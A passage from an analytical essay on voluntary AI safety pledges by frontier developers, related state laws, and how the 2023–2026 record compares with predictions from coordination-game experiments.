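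Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a three-step plan in September. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to Axios's December 2026 report *AI leaders beg*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call for a slowdown.

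The next joint pledge was much weaker. On 29 September the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". The accord has four layers: internal controls on models, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The signatories had already put several of these in place. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Because the accord mostly describes what the signatories already do, it is easy to keep but does little to raise the lowest level of care.

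In November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, rules to pace the frontier, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. One such limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that developers can build it safely. In January he had agreed with Hassabis about pausing if every competitor did. The two statements are compatible if he thinks a pause could never include every competitor. But they show how much his support for a pause depends on who would join it. Assurance from American rivals would not be enough for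 a developer mainly worried about China.

Amodei also argued that a company can benefit from being careful. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is anecdotal, and he has a stake in the conclusion. If he is right, though, the benefit of being more careful than rivals partly offsets the lost speed, so a developer gains less of a competitive advantage by being careless.

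On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's article *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits would move over time. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next word is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words.

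This would give developers a common scale, like the numbers 1 to 7, which they have lacked. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer at the limit could make its model more capable without changing its perplexity by using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

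None of these proposals had produced a binding agreement by early December 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

### Legal floors in three states

Three American states have turned some of the promises into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' report *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) says the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, calls it the first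 state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, which will begin in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

A legal floor could help a great deal in a minimum-effort game. If a law had forbidden the students in Texas to choose less than 3, each could have guaranteed themselves 90 cents a round instead of 70. But requirements to publish a framework, report incidents and hire an auditor compel disclosure without setting a minimum level of safeguards for a model. The fines are also small. A first violation in New York costs at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue.

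The laws may do more to help developers see what their rivals are doing, especially once auditors start checking the published claims. But federal legislation could override them. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in 2026 that would have overridden part of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the bill not clearly better than passing no bill, given how much state law it would have replaced.

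### The record against the predictions

The table compares the record up to December 2026 with the six predictions drawn from the experiments.

| Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|
| 1. In a pledge with fifteen or more signatories, one misses a clear commitment, then one that had kept its word weakens its precautions | Match |
| 2. Signatories keep specific, dated promises better than vague ones | Untestable with this evidence |
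| 3. Precautions that outsiders can check last longer | Too early, and the available scores can't test it |
| 4. Rivals follow a leader part of the way, and the leader later cuts back | Partial match |
| 5. Pledges that grow slowly from two or three developers do better | Nobody has tried it |
| 6. With a capable developer outside the pledge, a signatory weakens its commitments and cites competition | Match, with doubts about the cause |

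The first prediction had two parts, a missed commitment and a weakening. The six companies missing from METR's list fit the first part, and Anthropic's change of February 2026 fits the second. The missed commitment was easy to predict, because even if each of sixteen companies were 95% likely to meet a deadline, there would be a 56% chance that at least one missed it. The weakening was harder to predict, but Anthropic did not say that it was reacting to the missing frameworks, and most of the companies that failed to publish one were not its closest rivals.

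The second prediction is hard to test. Anyone can check whether a company published a framework by February 2025, but there is no agreed way to tell whether it took "appropriate" care, and more data won't solve that. Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria to score the White House promises. The Bletchley case is also weak evidence against the prediction, because the developers promised a specific action and most had not taken it six months later.

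The scores for protecting model weights are weak evidence for the third prediction. Companies did badly on this measure, and such protection is hard for outsiders to check. But Wang and colleagues gave credit only for public evidence, so a precaution that outsiders can't see would have scored badly even if every company had taken it. Anthropic's revisions are slightly better evidence. Between 2025 and 2026, it relaxed its protection against insiders and withdrew its unconditional promise, while adding reports that outsiders can read.

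The evidence for the fourth prediction is mixed. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023 and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Some companies later added filters similar to Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. Anthropic cut back its framework after 29 months, within the three years the prediction allowed. But without a common scale, nobody can say whether the rivals' versions were weaker. Anthropic also kept the precautions that its rivals had copied, whereas leaders in the laboratory experiments lowered their actual effort.

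Nobody has built a pledge the way the fifth prediction describes. The White House pledge began with seven companies and then added eight more at once. Earlier signatories scored higher than later ones, but they also included the largest developers and had had more time. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores. They probably had the most safety staff, regardless of which pledge they signed.

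Taken literally, the sixth prediction matches what happened. For example, xAI never signed the 2023 White House pledge, and Anthropic attributed its change to a "collective action problem" among developers. But Anthropic did not blame any particular outsider, and it said the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while others continue, had "not yet arisen".

Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise in case a rival was careless, not because it had seen a breach. Coordination often fails this way in minimum-effort games, and most of the Texas groups reached the lowest effort in much the same way. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also have withdrawn the promise, so the timing doesn't settle which game this is. The new promise to match careful rivals doesn't settle it either, because it requires nothing of Anthropic until the company has strong evidence about all of them.

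The matches are also less independent than they appear in the table, because the weakening in predictions 1, 4 and 6 comes from a single decision by Anthropic to change its wording. If Anthropic had kept the old wording for another year, all three results would look different.

### Other reasons for weakening a pledge

Commercial pressure could explain the same record even if the companies had no doubts about their rivals. Anthropic kept the safeguards it could afford and withdrew its promise about those likely to cost much more, as a company protecting its revenue would. It also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first had to apply it. That timing invites suspicion, but a company may well look hardest at a requirement just before it takes effect, and find real faults in it. Some decisions went against commercial interest. Altman said in September 2026 that OpenAI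 would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although the company was reportedly raising at least $30 billion privately at the time.

New evidence about risk explains OpenAI's stronger safeguards better than any theory of coordination does, but it does not explain Anthropic's weaker promise. To justify that change, the evidence would have had to show less danger than Anthropic had thought, and the company said only that its tests had become harder to interpret.

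Politics is the hardest explanation to separate from the coordination problem. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, it hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate developers by the time the most expensive safeguards became necessary. That hope gave it a reason to stay careful for a while even if its rivals did not. By 2026 the hope had faded. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers for voluntary early access to their models, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the review period had fallen from 90 days in an earlier version to 30. A developer that no longer expects help from government has less reason to hold out, like the Innsbruck students near the end of their game. Politics may have weakened the pledges by making developers less likely to get assurance about their rivals, which would make it part of the coordination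 problem rather than a separate explanation.

Three years of evidence from one industry is not enough to separate these explanations. The same few companies faced the same rivals, investors and governments at the same time, and they watched each other throughout. Laboratory researchers can run the same game with and without messages, but there is no group of similar developers that signed nothing, so nobody knows what precautions these companies would have taken without pledges. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without a promise to the White House, and Anthropic might have built its filters against biological weapons without a published policy.
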